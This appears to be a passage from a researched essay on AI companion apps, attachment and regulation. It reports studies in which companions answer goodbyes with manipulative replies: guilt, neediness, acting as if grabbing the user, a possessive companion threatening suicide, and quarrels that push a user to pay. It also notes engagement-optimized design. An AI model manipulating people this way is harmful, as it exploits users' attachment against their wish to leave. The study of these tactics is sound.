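Making a chatbot plainer may not prevent attachment either. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 people who already had AI companions talked to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, they had begun to see it much as they saw their own companions. The study measured how people perceived the chatbot, so it doesn't show whether they would have missed it. People without a companion might have reacted differently.

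### Companions that make it hard to leave

Some companion apps respond to a goodbye by trying to keep the user talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations with each app. After four exchanges, the simulated user said something like "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers judged whether the companion's reply was manipulative.

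| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the five apps that used such tactics. Including Flourish lowers it to 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?", which a human friend might also say. In about 13% of the manipulative replies, the companion acted as if it could physically stop the user from leaving.

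The audit doesn't explain why the apps behaved as they did. The researchers talked to popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and users create many of the characters on such platforms. A clingy reply may therefore come from a character's description or from romantic fiction in the model's training data, without anyone at the company having planned it, though the company still decides whether to leave that behavior in.

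To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The researchers randomly assigned the companion's reply, after which people could leave or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Companion's reply | Messages sent afterwards | Time before leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Wished the user a peaceful day | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
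| Said it needed the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| Said the user was leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Complained that it hadn't had an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Grabbed the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Said it had one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the plain goodbye did. The most effective one raised the number of messages about fifteenfold, but the extra conversation lasted less than a minute and a half. The researchers had also told people when to say goodbye, so participants may not have wanted to leave. In a sample of the conversations that continued, three-quarters of people repeated that they were leaving, and many did so politely, including one who said they would be back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

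People stayed mainly out of curiosity or to object, and neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the effect. This counts against De Freitas's later theory that companions keep people using them by making them feel responsible. But guilt may take longer than 15 minutes to develop, and the experiment did not test longer relationships.

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had begun a romance with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. Many companions ended nearly every message with a question. One kept asking a woman whether she really loved him, however often she said yes. When a student said he was tired of studying, another companion asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved.

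In the most serious case, a Character.AI companion that had become possessive threatened to kill itself when a woman tried to leave it. She said this scared her even though she knew the companion wasn't a real person. Another user had decided to delete Replika after her exams, but the farewell conversation made her doubt her decision.

Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions are built to keep users from leaving. Their interviews show that some companions do try to keep users from leaving, but the researchers did not study how companies had designed them. Another user had created the character that threatened suicide, basing it on a book character with a mental illness. The sample is small, and people chose which chats to share, so the study can't show how common such behaviour is.

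### What companies gain when people stay

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases, so most of them gain when people stay longer or come back more often. One woman told Chen and Hiniker that her AI boyfriend would get angry and block her, and that winning him back used up her free messages for the day, after which she had to pay to continue. The company may not have designed the quarrels for this purpose, but it profits from them and has little reason to stop them.

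A company can also train or adjust a companion to increase use without specifying a tactic. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, point out that the developers of XiaoIce, a companion chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, explicitly optimized it for engagement. Such optimization will favour clingy replies if they keep people talking.

Flourish, the only audited app without manipulative goodbyes, belongs to a public benefit corporation and focuses on wellbeing. It sold no premium extras at the time of the audit. This fits the commercial explanation, but one app isn't enough to establish it.

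Companies also have some reason to avoid manipulative goodbyes. In a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that these goodbyes made people more inclined to quit an app and criticize it to others. Needy and coercive replies had the strongest effect. Companies may therefore drop the replies that users resent and keep the ones that merely arouse curiosity. In the earlier experiment, the "one more thing" message kept people longest, yet only about 4% of those who replied to it reacted negatively.

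### Designs that help people leave or need less

The simplest remedy is to let users leave. In the experiment on goodbyes, people who got a friendly farewell sent almost no further messages, so a companion can evidently end a conversation politely without prolonging it. Chen and Hiniker also recommend that companions accept a breakup gracefully, stop adding a question to every message, and match the user's level of intimacy instead of always trying to raise it.

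Ending a long relationship with an AI companion is harder than ending a single conversation. Knox and colleagues note that these relationships have no natural endpoint, whereas human relationships end when people move away, grow apart or die. Giving a companion a fixed lifespan could be cruel, since children in the 1990s were upset when their Tamagotchi virtual pets died. Some Tamagotchis instead grew up, found a partner and left, which may be a gentler model.

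Poonsiriwong and colleagues have designed endings in more detail. They propose four principles: give users a clear ending, help them move on, treat roleplay as practice for real life, and direct them towards other people. In their prototypes, the companion is a cloud, which users would expect to disappear eventually. When a user, for example, contacts a friend despite social anxiety, the app congratulates them and asks whether they would like to finish. It then reviews what they have practised and lists times they have used it with real people.

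The team offers these prototypes as a starting point for developers and did not test them with users. One prototype fits poorly with the team's own evidence. In the Reddit posts they analysed, people who chose to end the relationship seemed to find closure more easily, but in this prototype the companion proposes the ending. A user could feel that the companion is leaving her, and being told she has outgrown it may not make that hurt less.

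A companion can also stay available while encouraging people to turn to friends and family. The best evidence for this is the experiment mentioned earlier, in which people who rehearsed a difficult conversation with an AI were more likely to go through with it. Those people already had someone to talk to and something to say, so a general suggestion to ring a friend may do less. The encouragement can also be mixed. When one of the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed said she wanted to go out and meet people, her companion agreed that she should, then added, "But until then, you always have me."

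Break reminders are easier to build, and California law already requires them for some users. But people can dismiss the message and carry on, and only those who have long sessions will see it. In the four-week trial of ChatGPT by Fang and colleagues, even the heaviest user averaged only 28 minutes a day, so a reminder after three hours would probably have reached nobody. It would also miss someone who opens a companion 15 times a day for 20 minutes at a time.

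Reminders to take a break could backfire if they annoy people into defending their relationship with the companion, or if a lonely person takes them as rejection. To detect this, researchers would need to compare people who get reminders with similar people who don't, and ask both groups weeks later about sleep, loneliness and time with others. Counting how many people close the app would not reveal these effects.

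### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Companies that make general assistants have written rules on reliance into the documents that guide their models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, allows reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, the constitution says Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

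Under a section OpenAI added to its Model Spec in October 2025, the assistant may be warm with people who see it as a companion, but should support their ties to the wider world and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance.

The two rules could lead to different answers for a man who has thought about spending his evenings with a chatbot and is content to do so. Anthropic's standard gives Claude a reason to respect his choice, while OpenAI's gives ChatGPT a reason to keep mentioning other people. The difference may be small in practice, since a model rarely has enough information to determine what someone would think on reflection, and both companies want their models to care about users' human relationships.

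OpenAI has tested whether its models follow such rules. In October 2025, it reported that an updated GPT-5 gave acceptable replies in 97% of difficult conversations involving emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version. In one of its examples, a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people, and the model replies that it wants to add to the good things people give the user, not replace them. Anthropic's published wellbeing tests from December 2025 covered replies to people at risk of suicide and the tendency to flatter users, which may encourage reliance but isn't a measure of it.

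The 97% score measures how well the replies met OpenAI's standard, not whether the users who received them became less dependent, saw more of their friends or coped better. A user could read an appropriate reply about human connection and still keep chatting late into the night.

### What the law requires

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) requires companies to have a procedure for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts, and to tell users that a chatbot is artificial if they could reasonably mistake it for a person. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break.

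An earlier version of the law would have more directly addressed companies' commercial incentive to increase use. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. The final law contains neither requirement.

A second California law, SB 1119, addresses some of these concerns, but only for children. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2026. It is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the law.

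From 1 July 2027, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), companies that allow children to use companion chatbots must limit them by default to one hour per session and two hours a day. Push notifications and memory of past conversations will generally be off, and only a parent can change these settings. Companies must also take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from:

- discouraging a child from taking breaks, or suggesting that they need to come back often
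- encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support
- claiming to have feelings, or expressing romantic interest in a child
- asking a child to spend money to keep the relationship going

Most of these rules aim to reduce how much time people spend with chatbots or how attached they become. Under the law, chatbots also may not discourage children from taking health or safety worries to a suitable adult, which protects one kind of human contact. The law does not require a companion to help a child cope better.

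The switch between the two laws also seems to leave a gap. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) explain that the new law repeals the three-hour reminder when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the new duties start six months later. As the law is written, California will require neither the old reminders nor the new limits during those months, though companies can keep the reminders voluntarily.

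New York's law on AI companions has been in force since November 2025 and protects adults as well as children. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also notify users that the companion is not human at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. The notice does not have to suggest a break.

China has also regulated human-like AI services. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft rules that came closer to addressing dependence itself. The rules would bar companies from designing services with the goal of replacing human contact or creating dependence, require them to remind people to pause after two hours of continuous use, and prohibit them from obstructing users who want to leave.

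None of the rules described here requires a company to find out how people fare after they stop using a companion. SB 243 requires annual reports from July 2027, but these cover referrals to crisis services and procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. Adam's Law requires companies to assess the risk of severe psychological harm to children before they release a new chatbot, and to submit to independent audits. A company could study former users as part of that assessment, but the law doesn't require it to.

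### Who could lose from these limits

Adults may reasonably object to a company or government deciding how much they should talk to a chatbot, since nobody limits how long they read novels or talk to family on the phone. The objection is weaker when the user also wants to cut down. Knox and colleagues compare some companion designs to giving a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to quit. Helping that person stop serves one of their own wishes, which isn't true of someone who doesn't want to stop. A company can't tell the two apart from hours of use alone.

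Rules for children can affect adults too. Under Adam's Law, a company that does not check ages must apply the children's protections to everyone, and it can't lift the default limits for a user until it knows that the user is an adult. A widower who refuses to upload his identity card to a companion app could be limited to two hours a day.

Limits may do the most harm to people who have nobody else. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, based on the same 16 interviews, some people had turned to a companion because they lacked support from others. Participants said the relationships had improved their wellbeing and taught them social skills, though some also compared the relationships to a drug they could not quit. De Freitas cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from taking their own lives. These are self-reports with no comparison group, but they are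 a reason to be careful about removing support before something can replace it.

If a person has no friends, suggesting that they call one may only remind them of that. Referring a teenager to her parents poses a similar problem if they are the reason she is unhappy. Adam's Law lets chatbots give children information about abuse and neglect, but a chatbot that must not encourage her to rely on it for emotional support could become too cautious to comfort her at all.

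Companies can also harm users by changing a companion too suddenly. Grief after such changes is well documented, and for some users the loss is severe. In one survey that De Freitas describes, Replika users said they felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a close family member.

Adam's Law could cause more children to lose their AI companions suddenly, because most of its duties do not apply to companies that exclude children. Character.AI had already banned users under 18 from open-ended chat, and some of those users called the ban "absolute hell". Poonsiriwong and colleagues consider that ban necessary but object to the way companies end such relationships, with no farewell and no help with what comes next.
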